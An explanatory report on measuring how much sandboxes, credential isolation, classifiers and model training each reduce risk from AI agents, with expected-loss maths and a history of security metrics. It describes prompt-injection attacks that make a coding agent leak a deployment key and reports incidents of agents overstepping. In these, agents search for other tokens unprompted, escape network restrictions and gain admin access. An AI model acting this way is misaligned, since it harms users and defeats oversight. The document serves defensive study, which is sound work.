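# Measuring how much architectural controls and model training each reduce the risk from AI agents

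## What are the two kinds of protection for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). The software around the model, called the harness, gives it context and tools and carries out the actions it calls for. Companies now give agents a great deal of access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says the company routinely grants its Claude models enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected outright a year earlier.

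Developers protect AI agents in two ways. Architectural controls limit what an agent can do. They are enforced by software outside the model and hold whatever the model outputs. Model-level protection relies on learned judgement, either the agent's own or that of another model that screens what the agent reads. Most deployed agents have some of both. Researchers need a clear line between the two before they can measure how much each contributes, but published sources draw that line in different places.

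### From a web page to a stolen key

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to fix a failing build. The assistant can read outside web pages and repositories, run shell commands and use a deployment key, a secret that lets its holder publish new versions of a company's software. On one of the pages it reads, an attacker has planted an instruction for coding assistants to send their deployment key to an outside server as part of the repair. This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in content an agent reads to make it act against its user.

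*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual agent loop: the model receives instructions from the developer and the user, produces a tool call, gets the result back in its context and repeats. The attack works because the model processes trusted instructions and untrusted results as a single sequence, with only textual markers between them. A sentence on a web page can therefore pass for one from the user. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) lists several other entry points in a code repository, including the README file, instruction files that load automatically, comments in the source code and the output of commands.

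If the model follows the planted line, it writes a command that reads the key and sends it to the attacker, and the harness runs the command. Without restrictions, a shell command has all of the user's privileges. The attacker then publishes a corrupted release, which harms everyone who installs it.

Something close to this happened to Cline, a coding agent, in February 2026. According to the AI Incident Database, an unknown actor reportedly obtained publishing credentials by combining prompt injection in Cline's automated issue-sorting workflow with a weakness in its build system. The intruder then released an unauthorised version of Cline that installed another program on users' machines. Cline's developer said the program was not malicious and reported no evidence that user data had leaked.

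### Protection that rests on learned judgement

The first chance to stop the attack comes when the page's text enters the agent's context. An injection classifier is a model that reads incoming content and flags anything that looks like a planted instruction. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that its coding agent, Claude Code, still receives flagged text, but with a warning to treat it as suspect and return to what the user asked for. If the classifier misses the planted instruction, the agent reads it like any other text.

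Training against injection changes the agent's own model so that it keeps to the user's task even when it reads the planted instruction. StruQ puts trusted instructions and untrusted data in separate parts of a structured input and fine-tunes the model to tell them apart. *RATION* (2026) summarises a newer method, SecOPD, which generates responses to inputs that contain an injection and scores them, token by token, against what a reference model does with the same input without the injection.

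Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that would cause harm. It would protect the deployment key if the model treated sending a secret to an unknown server as harmful in itself. An attacker's obvious response is to disguise the transfer as an ordinary setup step, so that little about it looks harmful.

### Limits that software enforces outside the model

Mediation checks every tool call or data flow against a policy before it takes effect, so it can still block the harmful command if all of those protections fail and the model produces it. A policy for the coding assistant could allow downloads from a package library and forbid any transfer of the key. Research systems such as CaMeL and Progent apply policies of this kind. Security engineers call the component that checks requests a reference monitor, and they require that no request can bypass it.

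A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, processes and network an agent can reach. OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs tasks in one by default, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox for Claude Code in which commands can change files only in the working directory. Their network traffic passes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that connects only to approved domains. These limits also apply to any program that a command starts. The sandbox needs both file and network limits, because a hijacked agent could send out any secret it can read if the network were open, and could alter files to escape the sandbox and regain network access if the file system were open. In the running example, the command would run but fail to reach the attacker's server.

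Credential isolation keeps passwords, keys and tokens out of the agent's reach, or limits what each one permits. In its deployment guide, Anthropic recommends keeping the key in a proxy outside the agent's environment. The proxy adds the key to the agent's requests, so the agent never sees it. In the web version of Claude Code, a similar proxy also checks each attempt to upload code, for instance to confirm that it goes only to the permitted branch of the project. An assistant with this setup has no deployment key to give away, but it could still misuse whatever the proxy allows, for example by uploading bad code to the permitted branch.

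### Likelihood and damage

Model-level protection lowers the chance that the agent attempts a harmful act, while architectural controls limit what an attempt can achieve. Anthropic similarly splits risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, which its engineers call the blast radius. The usual formula for risk multiplies the two.

The two kinds of protection also offer different assurances. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that training a model never to do something gives a statistical guarantee that depends on the inputs and the context. A monitor that correctly denies forbidden requests 99% of the time misses 1% of them, and an attacker can deliberately search for requests it will miss.

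An architectural control works only if its policy is right, the software enforcing it works, and every route passes through that software. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, sets out these conditions and describes a case in which the policy was wrong. An instruction hidden in a code file led Claude Code to read secret keys and leak them through a network command. The harness required human approval for many commands that could send data out. The approval check worked as written, but the list it relied on mistakenly let this command run without approval.

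The same researchers argue that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, using its good behaviour to reduce the demands on other defences but never as the only defence. They concede that architectural controls take engineering effort and make the agent slower and less useful. A sandbox that lets the assistant edit the project folder also lets it wreck the folder, because file permissions contain no information about what the user wanted. Telling a wanted deletion from an unwanted one requires something that can interpret the request, such as the model.

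### Cases on the border

Claude Code's auto mode can be placed in either group, depending on whether protections are classified by position or by mechanism. Before a shell command runs, a second language model compares it with the user's messages and a list of forbidden kinds of action, then blocks it or lets it through. This is mediation because the check happens outside the agent, but the check itself relies on learned judgement. When Anthropic tested the system, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. The second sample is small, but in most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier identified the danger and then wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. The engineers withhold the agent's explanations and all tool results from the classifier, so that neither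 a persuasive agent nor a planted instruction can influence it directly. This makes an attack harder, but the check is still probabilistic.

For measurement, it is useful to classify a protection by what has to go right for it to hold. If a model has to judge correctly, the protection is model-level, wherever it sits in the system. Auto mode's approving model is therefore a model-level protection. The fixed rules around it, such as the one that passes searches and file reads without review, are architectural, so this one feature mixes both kinds. In some other systems, a language model writes the policy and ordinary code enforces it, including any mistakes the model made.

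Human approval relies on a person rather than a trained model or a fixed rule, but people stop reading what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. It also describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. They stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment with nothing of their own to lose, so developers on real projects may well do better.

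A defensive prompt is text that a developer adds to the context, such as a reminder to treat web pages purely as information. It is neither training nor enforcement, because it doesn't change the model's weights and can't stop a model that ignores it. Its effect depends on the model's learned tendency to follow instructions, which places it closer to model-level protection, but sources classify it differently. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency, lists prompt engineering under system-level controls and network permissions under human oversight. Anthropic groups system prompts with the model. Wang and colleagues put defensive prompts and injection classifiers in a separate "text level". A published figure for "system-level defences" may therefore cover reminders in a prompt, a sandbox, or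 both, and two such figures are comparable only if they cover the same defences.

### Where the harm comes from

The planted web page is an attack by an outsider, but harm can also come from a malicious user who deliberately directs the agent to do damage. An injection classifier has no injection to detect in this case, because the harmful instruction comes through the channel the agent is supposed to obey. Refusal training is the model-level protection aimed at malicious users. Architectural controls help to the extent that someone other than the user sets them, because a developer who configures the sandbox on a personal laptop can also turn it off.

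An attacker can also reach an agent through an unsuspecting user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt supplied to them. The prompt mixed routine-looking setup steps with instructions to read stored cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude followed these instructions in 24 of 25 runs. The company's engineers concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic work against this kind of attack, because the request appeared to the model to come from the user.

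The third source is an agent that oversteps unprompted. One agent in Anthropic's incident log ran into an authentication error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other tokens it could use. The coding assistant might do the same with its deployment key, even without an attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a far more serious case at OpenAI, during internal training and evaluation with some model-level safeguards switched off. Agents used a shared package service to get around their network restrictions, compromised the infrastructure of the AI model host Hugging Face, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

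Credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it, whichever of the three sources of risk is involved. Model-level protection depends more on the source, since a model that ignores planted text may still overreach on its own. A test built from injected web pages measures only the risk from planted text.

### Attack success rate, utility and the attacker's knowledge

Every security measurement depends on a threat model, a statement of what an attacker controls, knows and wants. In the running example, the attacker controls one web page, has no access to the model's internals and wants the key.

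The most common measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts judged successful. Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts per configuration. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an ASR of 19.03% (137 successes) in Codex's Full Access mode and 5.83% (42 successes) when Codex's automatic reviewer checked its actions. None of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode succeeded.

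Whether an attack is judged successful depends on what the test counts. If the coding assistant issues the command to send its key and the sandbox blocks the connection, the attack succeeds in a test that counts harmful commands but fails in one that counts stolen keys. The sandbox could therefore appear to have no effect in the first test.

An ASR also depends on how hard the attacker tries. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it. The attacks in the Trajectory Labs test were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, a model outside the comparison, so none of the tested systems faced an attack tuned to its own weaknesses. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7's ASR on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan was about 0.1% for single attempts and 5–6% after 100 adaptive ones. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) notes that injection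 detectors and fine-tuned models often do well on fixed sets of attacks but fail against sophisticated adaptive ones.

Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes with a defence in place. Cutting the coding assistant off from all outside text would bring the ASR for planted web pages to zero, but the assistant could no longer look up documentation. Wang and colleagues found that existing benchmarks can understate this loss of utility because they mostly use tasks that the user's prompt specifies completely. A defence can therefore suppress everything the agent reads along the way and still score well. When they tested eight defences on tasks in which the agent has to act on what it finds, such as following a configuration file, none combined strong, explainable protection with high utility and low delay.

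## What does "risk reduction" mean in numbers?

A protection reduces risk to the extent that it lowers expected loss, the average damage to be expected over some period, such as a year. For an AI agent under attack, expected loss is the product of four factors:

expected loss = number of attack campaigns × chance that the agent attempts the harmful act × chance that the attempt takes effect × loss when it does

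A campaign is everything one attacker does to pursue one goal, whether that is planting one web page or a hundred. An ASR covers at most the two middle factors.

Security analysts and insurers already use formulas of this kind. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) estimates the yearly damage from AI-assisted attackers by combining the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report on insuring AI agents, multiplies severity, probability and usage. Its usage term suits an agent that oversteps unprompted, because every task is an opportunity to do so even when no attacker is involved.

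Multiplying averages gives the right answer only if the factors are unrelated. If attackers try hardest against the agents that hold the most valuable keys, the product of the averages will be too low. Analysts can reduce this error by calculating the risk from each type of attack separately and adding the results. Murray and colleagues model nine types but still advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

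### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company's coding assistant holds a deployment key and faces 50 attack campaigns a year, each of one attempt. The assistant follows the planted instruction in 20% of attempts, nothing stops it when it does, and each successful attack costs the company $100,000. The expected loss is 50 × 0.2 × 1 × $100,000, or $1,000,000 a year.

Training against injection lowers the 20% to 1% and the expected loss to $50,000. A sandbox doesn't change the 20%, but it makes 70% of attackers' goals impossible, for example because they need a connection to an unapproved server. With the sandbox and no training, the expected loss is $300,000.

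The absolute reduction is the loss before minus the loss after, which is $950,000 for training and $700,000 for the sandbox. The relative reduction divides that difference by the loss before, giving 95% and 70%. A company deciding whether a protection is worth its price needs the absolute figure, which depends on how much risk there was to begin with. If the company faced five campaigns a year, both relative figures would stay the same and both absolute figures would shrink to a tenth. The absolute figure also shrinks when another protection is already in place. Added to the trained assistant, the sandbox still removes 70% of the remaining loss, but that is only $35,000, so it is hard to credit either layer with a fixed share.

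### Which factor each protection changes

In general, model-level protection lowers the chance of an attempt, and architectural controls lower the chance that an attempt takes effect. One exception is the reviewing model in Claude Code's auto mode, a model-level protection that stops attempts from taking effect. Credential isolation can also reduce the loss by narrowing what a key permits. No protection directly controls the number of campaigns, although attackers may turn to easier targets.

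An ASR combines the two middle factors. An ASR of 5% could come from an agent that rarely attempts the harmful act and has nothing to stop it, or from one that always attempts it but has a harness that blocks 95% of attempts. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) separates these cases by recording the traffic between the agent and its model. It then classifies each attack by one of four outcomes: the model refused, the model stopped partway, the agent's software blocked the act, or the attack succeeded.

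Models can attempt far more attacks than succeed. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested two small open models behind a monitor that allows only the tool calls a user's task requires. Across 156 attack episodes per model, the models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of episodes, but the attacker's goal was carried out in only 1.3% and 7.7%.

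### One attempt and a hundred

Attackers can usually try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In the invented example, each attempt against the trained assistant has a 1% chance of success (p), so an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Against the untrained assistant, 100 attempts are almost certain to succeed. Training therefore removes about 37% of the risk, down from 95% for a single attempt. The sandbox still removes 70%, because the goals it blocks remain impossible however many times the attacker tries.

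| Attempts per campaign | Success with no protection | Success with training | Success with sandbox | Risk removed by training | Risk removed by sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 6% | 95% | 70% |
| 10 | 89% | 10% | 27% | 89% | 70% |
| 35 | over 99.9% | 29.7% | 30.0% | 70.3% | 70% |
| 36 | over 99.9% | 30.4% | 30.0% | 69.6% | 70% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 30% | 37% | 70% |

The order flips at 36 attempts. Up to 35, training is the better protection, and from 36 onwards the sandbox is.

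The sandbox keeps its advantage only because it blocks the same goals every time. A filter that blocked a random 70% of harmful commands would look identical in a test with one attempt, since both leave the attacker a 6% chance. Over 100 attempts, however, the attacker would have a 99.8% chance of getting past the filter at least once. The example also assumes that each attacker has one particular goal. An attacker who would settle for any damage could switch to a goal the sandbox permits, so the sandbox would remove much less than 70% of the risk.

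### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes the same p for every goal, but agents resist some attacks far better than others. Suppose that after training, attempts succeed half the time for 2% of goals and never for the other 98%. The average success rate per attempt is still 1%, yet after 100 attempts the attacker's chance of success is only 2%. Training then removes 98% of the risk, and it reduces risk at least as much as the sandbox does at any number of attempts.

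In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that this spread matters in practice. They repeatedly sampled answers to 100 harmful prompts from two versions of Meta's Llama 2 while varying settings that control how random the output is. The success rate for a single sample stayed near 20% over most of the range, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 samples rose with randomness, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small chance.

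Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, build the spread into the formula. They let p vary between goals according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of attempts N, the chance of at least one success is approximately

1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

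where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The attacker's chance of failing shrinks as a power of N, which is much slower than the exponential decline when p is the same for every goal. A small α means that many goals are close to immune.

With α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, the average p is again 1%. The trained assistant's risk after 100 attempts is then about 22%, compared with 63% under the simple formula, and the sandbox becomes the less risky option only after about 325 attempts. So after the same number of attempts, one trained agent can be riskier than the sandbox while another with the same single-attempt ASR is less risky.

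Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per goal to predict success rates at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. Their data come from jailbreaks, in which a user tries to talk a model out of its refusals, so the fitted curves may not carry over to agents. However, agent tests also show the effect of some goals being more vulnerable than others. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Sonnet 5 with extended thinking, 0.3% of attempts succeeded. These successes occurred in only seven scenarios, whereas about 18 would have had at least one success if all the scenarios had been equally vulnerable.

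Attackers who learn from failure can push the error the other way. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker that started with injections found mostly on real websites and rewrote each one after every failure, using the agent's response as a guide, for up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks. The original injections succeeded 0.49% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Independent attempts at that rate would succeed on 27% of tasks, but the adaptive attacker succeeded on 65%. Against Sonnet 5, the original injections succeeded 2.05% of the time, which would imply success on 73% of tasks, but the adaptive attacker succeeded on only 31%. Sonnet 5 was about four times as likely as GPT-5.5 to give way on the first attempt, but about half as likely to give way within 64 attempts.

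Testers therefore can't use a single-attempt ASR alone to calculate the risk from a persistent attacker. They have to run repeated attempts and report how many they allowed.

### Limiting the number of attempts

Anthropic points out in the same system card that repeated attempts also give defenders more chances to notice an attack. If each failed attempt has a probability d of exposing the attacker and ending the campaign, an attacker with no other limit succeeds with probability p / (p + d − pd). In the invented example, with the same p for every goal and a d of 5%, the risk is 83% for the unprotected assistant, 25% for the sandboxed one, and 17% for the trained one. Training now removes 80% of the risk, which is again more than the sandbox removes.

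The number of attempts an attack needs is itself a useful measure. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public prompt-injection contest, teams that eventually got past a text classifier made 89 submissions on average before their first success, while teams that beat a language model acting as judge made 506. A monitor would have had far more opportunities to catch the second group, though the averages leave out teams that never succeeded, and individual teams varied enormously.

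Software can also cap the number of attempts. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a fully compromised agent that keeps asking a human reviewer to approve harmful actions, with no other control in place. With no cap, the agent eventually got a severe action through in every episode. That fell to 37% of episodes when the software allowed two requests and 17% when it allowed only one. The reviewer's error rates were assumptions, but in general a hard limit on k stops a small error rate per request from compounding into a near-certain failure.

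### Losses that an attack success rate leaves out

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that nine out of ten successful attacks cost $1,000 and the tenth costs $991,000, so the average loss is still $100,000. The company replaces its deployment key with one that can publish only a minor test package, which limits the loss from any attack to $10,000. The average loss per successful attack falls to $1,900, and the expected yearly loss falls from $1,000,000 to $19,000.

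This narrower key removes 98% of the risk, more than training does in the single-attempt case, but the attack success rate (ASR) stays at 20%. The ASR can just as easily overstate a reduction in risk. A filter that stopped only the attacks that cause small losses would cut the ASR from 20% to 2% but remove less than 1% of the expected loss.

A company can also reduce the loss by undoing damage. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) multiplies the size of a harm by the share that nobody reverses. The reversed share is the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of then repairing it. If a company spots 80% of corrupted releases early enough and can fully withdraw half of those, it reverses 40% of the damage. That share may be lowest when it matters most, because a capable attacker will suppress logs and try to do damage faster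 than the company can repair it.

Some tests measure harm with a severity score instead of money. Aljumaily and colleagues rate each action from 0 to 10, with 3 for writing a file and 10 for sending out confidential data. In a simulation where the model always obeys the attacker, 23% of attacks still got past their task-bound monitor, but the average harm was only 0.69. The successful attacks scored low on the scale, such as putting a false statement in a report the agent was allowed to write. However, the scores are based on the tool used, not the content, so a false pressure reading at an industrial plant also scores 3. The engineers who rely on that reading might rate it far higher.

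### Rates and guarantees

An attack success rate (ASR) is a statistical estimate based on a sample of attacks. If 6,000 attempts drawn at random from a population of attacks all fail, the true success rate for that population is below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence. At a rate of 0.05%, 1,000 independent attempts would still have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. The estimate also covers only attacks like those tested. Writing about a real run of 6,000 failed attempts, Willison (2026), a software developer, warned that a more sophisticated attacker might still get through.

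Architectural controls can instead guarantee that no action of a certain class takes effect, however often the attacker tries, as long as the policy is right and the software enforcing it works. The monitor in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* offers this guarantee for tool calls beyond what the user's request authorises, assuming also that nobody compromises the tools or the approval channel. The guarantee doesn't cover covert channels, which leak information through side effects such as timing. It also doesn't cover harm done through permitted actions, which is why the false report got through.

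Flaws in the policy or the code weaken the guarantee quickly. When the simulation dropped each policy rule with 20% probability, average harm rose from 0.69 to 1.62. The quality of the checks mattered even more. Of 33 working attack variants, a simple version of the monitor's argument checks would have let through 18, a hardened version would have let through 6, and the task-bound monitor would have let through 1.

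To use a guarantee in the risk formula, an analyst has to estimate the chance that its assumptions fail. In the invented example, a 2% chance that the sandbox has a hole every attacker can use would lower its risk reduction only slightly, from 70% to 68.6%. But such a hole would expose the company to all campaigns at once, whereas the errors of a classifier with a 2% error rate are spread over many campaigns. Two protections with the same expected loss can therefore have very different chances of a disastrous year.

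### Comparing defences at equal utility

An agent that does nothing has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, and one that refuses half of all tasks at random halves its ASR without getting any better at resisting attacks. The ASRs of two defences are therefore comparable only when the agent completes about the same share of tasks under each.

On the smaller of the two models that Aljumaily and colleagues tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, two defences each cut the share of attacks that reached their goal from 66% to 10%, but they differed widely in how many legitimate tasks the agent completed. One defence marked outside text as untrusted and had the model screen it for injections, and the agent completed 37% of legitimate tasks. The other used fixed rules to check the arguments of each tool call, and the agent completed 73%. The undefended agent completed 50%, partly because it often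 took unauthorised actions unprompted, which the rules blocked.

The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, gave the opposite result. Utility was almost perfect under both defences, but the screening cut the attack success rate to 0%, compared with 21% for the rules. All the attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapted to the screening might have succeeded more often.

A tester can set beforehand how much loss of utility is acceptable. Aljumaily and colleagues chose a margin of 10 percentage points and required the whole 95% confidence interval for the change in task completion to stay above −10. On the smaller model, the measured change with their strictest monitor and the screening combined was −6 points, with an interval from −21 to +9. The combination failed the test because 78 legitimate episodes per defence were too few to rule out a loss of 10 points or more.

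False alarms also build up over a long task. In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, GPT-6 Astra was the most accurate of the general-purpose models at detecting injections, but it wrongly flagged about 14% of harmless pages. If a harness blocked every flagged page and the errors were independent, a task that involved ten harmless pages would have a 79% chance of at least one false block. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged about 4%, which lowers that chance to 34%, but it missed more attacks. A fair comparison would adjust both detectors to the same false-alarm rate and then count the attacks each one missed.

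## Why have security measurements been so hard to validate?

Each factor in the expected-loss formula needs a validated measurement. A security measurement is valid if systems that score well on it later suffer smaller losses than systems that score badly. Researchers were looking for such measurements long before AI agents existed, mostly for operating systems, company networks and passwords, but they validated few of the many they proposed. NIST noted in a report how little anyone had published about metrics that had proved useful in practice.

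### Borrowing from reliability engineering

In 1985 the US Department of Defense published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for grading the security of computer systems. A higher grade meant more extensive safeguards and more careful development. But *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) pointed out that the grades didn't measure how often attackers would succeed. An owner couldn't even be sure that a system with a higher grade was more secure in use.

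Littlewood and colleagues wanted a measure like those for reliability, which estimate how long a machine will run before it fails. Time is a poor yardstick for deliberate attacks, because a system that nobody attacks can run forever without a breach. An attacker can also practise on a different copy of the system before touching the real one. They therefore proposed to measure the attacker's effort, which includes money, time and skill. If E is the effort attackers spend before the next breach, the system's security function is

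R(e) = P(E > e)

This is the chance that the system withstands an attack involving effort e.

If every extra unit of effort is equally likely to produce a breach, then E, the effort needed for a breach, follows an exponential distribution, which its average fully describes. Littlewood and colleagues saw reasons to doubt that the likelihood stays constant. Attackers probably try their most promising ideas first, so their chances should fall as they go on. They also learn from their failures, which should raise their chances. These effects might cancel out, but only experiments could show whether they do.

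R(e) might also level off above zero, which would mean that some attacks fail however much the attacker spends. In the invented example, the sandbox permanently blocks 70% of attackers' goals, so R(e) never falls below 0.7.

Even with a perfectly measured R(e), an owner could not estimate how many breaches to expect next year without also knowing how much effort attackers will spend. Littlewood and colleagues set that problem aside because attacker effort is hard to determine and depends heavily on where and how the system operates.

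### Students as attackers

To get data, Littlewood and colleagues suggested having "tame" attackers attack a chosen system while researchers recorded and interviewed them. Two researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden ran such experiments with students. According to the *Conference Report* from COMPASS '96, a meeting on computer assurance, they used students because real data was not available. The times to breach appeared to follow an exponential distribution with an average of four hours. Under that distribution, an attacker would have a 22% chance of a breach within one hour and an 86% chance within eight.

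In the full analysis, *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) limit this result to one phase of an attack. They propose that attackers first learn about the system, then try standard attacks, and finally have to invent new ones. They expect breaches to be much more likely in the second phase than in the other two. The exponential pattern appeared only in that phase, where it suggests that ordinary reliability methods could work.

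The experiment showed that researchers can measure an attacker's effort. However, a well-defended system already resists the standard attacks, so its security depends mostly on the phase when attackers invent new ones, and the data showed no regular pattern in that phase. Students may also differ from criminals in skill, patience and motive.

### The argument from brittleness

By 2006, specialists were arguing over whether to attempt security metrics at all. USENIX, a computing association, published an account of a debate at the security metrics workshop MetriCon 1.0. Andrew Jaquith argued that digital security lacked the management methods other fields had. He conceded that measurement without models would not be enough in the long run, but wanted to "get started measuring something, for Heaven's sake". Steve Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, answered that software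 is too brittle for security metrics to be feasible.

Manufacturers can rate a safe by how long it resists a burglar with specified tools. Software has no comparable rating, because a single bug can make a strong defence useless. Extra layers of defence help less than they seem to, because an attacker with a copy of the system can work on each layer separately.

Suppose that each of three layers of defense fails against one attempt in 100 (the numbers are invented). An attacker who can defeat the layers one at a time, reusing what worked on the earlier ones, needs about 300 attempts on average. An attacker who must pass all three in a single attempt, and start over after each failure, needs about a million. Bellovin knew of no way to build software that reliably forces attackers to start over, and concluded that meaningful measures of strength were out of reach for the foreseeable future.

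This argument applies better to whole systems than to their components. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu, 2016) reports great success in measuring the strength of cryptographic building blocks, and counts password guessability among the better-understood metrics. In both cases the analyst can specify the attacker's method and count the steps it takes. An attacker who steals the key or tricks the user can skip those steps, so the strength of a component is weak evidence of the strength of the system.

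In *Measuring Security*, Stolfo, Bellovin and Evans say that any security metric has to rest on assumptions and abstractions. One of their goals for the field is to classify defences by the policies they can enforce and the attacks those policies can stop. They consider this less ambitious than searching for universal laws that give strong quantitative predictions.

### Many metrics, little validation

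Vilhelm Verendel's *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009) classifies much of the work on measuring security published between 1981 and 2008 by what it tried to measure, what it assumed and how it was validated. The methods came from computer science, economics and reliability theory, but for most of them it remained "strikingly unclear" whether they were valid for systems in actual use.

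A reply on the Shostack + Friends Blog, *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, objected that Verendel's target was too broad, since nobody could represent "health" correctly with a number either, yet doctors usefully measure many aspects of it. The comparison is fair, but doctors trust blood pressure because long studies have linked it to strokes and heart disease, and few security metrics have such evidence.

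Pendleton and colleagues sort the metrics into four groups, by whether they describe a system's weaknesses, its defences, the threats against it or the resulting state of security.

| What the metric describes | Example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses | Guesses needed to recover a password | The count depends on the cracking program |
| Defences | Share of past attacks that a tool detects | New attacks may look different |
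| Threats | Attacks arriving per hour | The count doesn't show how many would succeed |
| State of security | Share of computers under an attacker's control | The defender may miss some of them |

Some plausible metrics can improve while security gets worse. A system's attack surface, for example, is roughly the number and severity of the ways to attack it from outside. Uninstalling a security program can shrink the attack surface but leave the computer less secure.

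Pendleton and colleagues found that researchers understood the strength of individual defences much better than the combined strength of several. The usual approach is to hire a red team, a group that attacks the system with its owner's permission, and record how many person-days it needs to get in. An owner can compare two systems this way if the same team attacks both, but the result depends on how closely that team resembles real attackers.

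### Attackers change their methods

A machine's past failure rate predicts its future failures if people keep using it in the same way. Attackers, however, drop methods that fail and invent ones that the system's owner hadn't thought of.

The history of memory protection shows how an accurate security test can still be a poor guide to later losses. Attackers used to break into programs by injecting their own code into memory and running it. Operating systems then adopted Data Execution Prevention, which stops a program from running code in any part of memory it can write to. A test of this defense against injected code could have been accurate, but attackers switched to reusing fragments of code already in the program. Defenders responded by shuffling where that code sits in memory, and attackers learned to work out the new layout from a single leaked address.

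How much attackers' adaptation undermines measurement depends on how hard it is for them to switch methods. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, notes that switching usually takes resources, and that probabilities are very useful in practice if analysts assume realistic limits on attackers' knowledge and money. Littlewood and colleagues also doubted that adaptation ruled out measurement. To a system's owner, a newly invented attack looks much like an unforeseen accident, and reliability engineers already deal with those. Past rates are therefore most useful over short periods and against attackers who have little reason to switch.

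### Attempts and breaches that nobody counts

Calculating how often defences fail requires a count of attempted attacks as well as successful ones, but public breach records contain only the successful ones. Suppose one company suffers ten breaches in a year and another suffers five. If the first faced 1,000 attempts and the second faced 100, the first company's defences failed 1% of the time and the second's failed 5%.

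The count of breaches is also incomplete. Pendleton and colleagues cite a study of zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws unknown to defenders. These attacks lasted a median of 240 days before anyone disclosed the flaw, and in one case 900 days. A company that improves its monitoring will find more of its breaches and may appear to be getting less secure.

Littlewood and colleagues imagined an observer of a security test who knows of every breach, including those that the owner and even the attacker miss. Comparing the owner's count with the observer's would show how optimistic the owner is. No real company network has such an observer, but the operator of a single checkpoint that attackers have to pass through, such as a login page, can count most of the attempts made there.

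### Losses that are too rare to compare

Herley gives the example of an attack that hits one user in a million each year. Researchers would probably have to follow millions of users for several years to find out whether a countermeasure helps.

Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. A standard calculation shows that they need to follow about 47 million users for a year in each of two groups, one with the countermeasure and one without, if the countermeasure halves the risk. If it prevents 99% of the attacks, they need about 8 million in each group. Weak protections against rare events are therefore the hardest to validate, even though several together might be worth having.

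Littlewood and colleagues recommended starting with systems that need only modest security, because only those have enough breaches to study. Reliability researchers had already been able to verify modest failure rates for software, but not extremely low ones. The size of losses is even harder to estimate, because a few severe incidents can make up most of the total.

### Companies that buy controls are different

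Comparing many companies with and without a control can also mislead, because companies that expect attacks are more likely to buy protection. *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (Woods and Böhme, 2021) reviewed studies of cyber losses and of measures against them, and found that simple comparisons can link higher security spending, or even installing software updates, to more frequent breaches.

An invented example shows how this happens. Of 100 large companies, 80 have a certain control, and of 100 small companies, 20 have it. The control halves the chance of a breach in both groups:

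| Companies | Breach rate with the control | Breach rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 20% (16 of 80) | 40% (8 of 20) |
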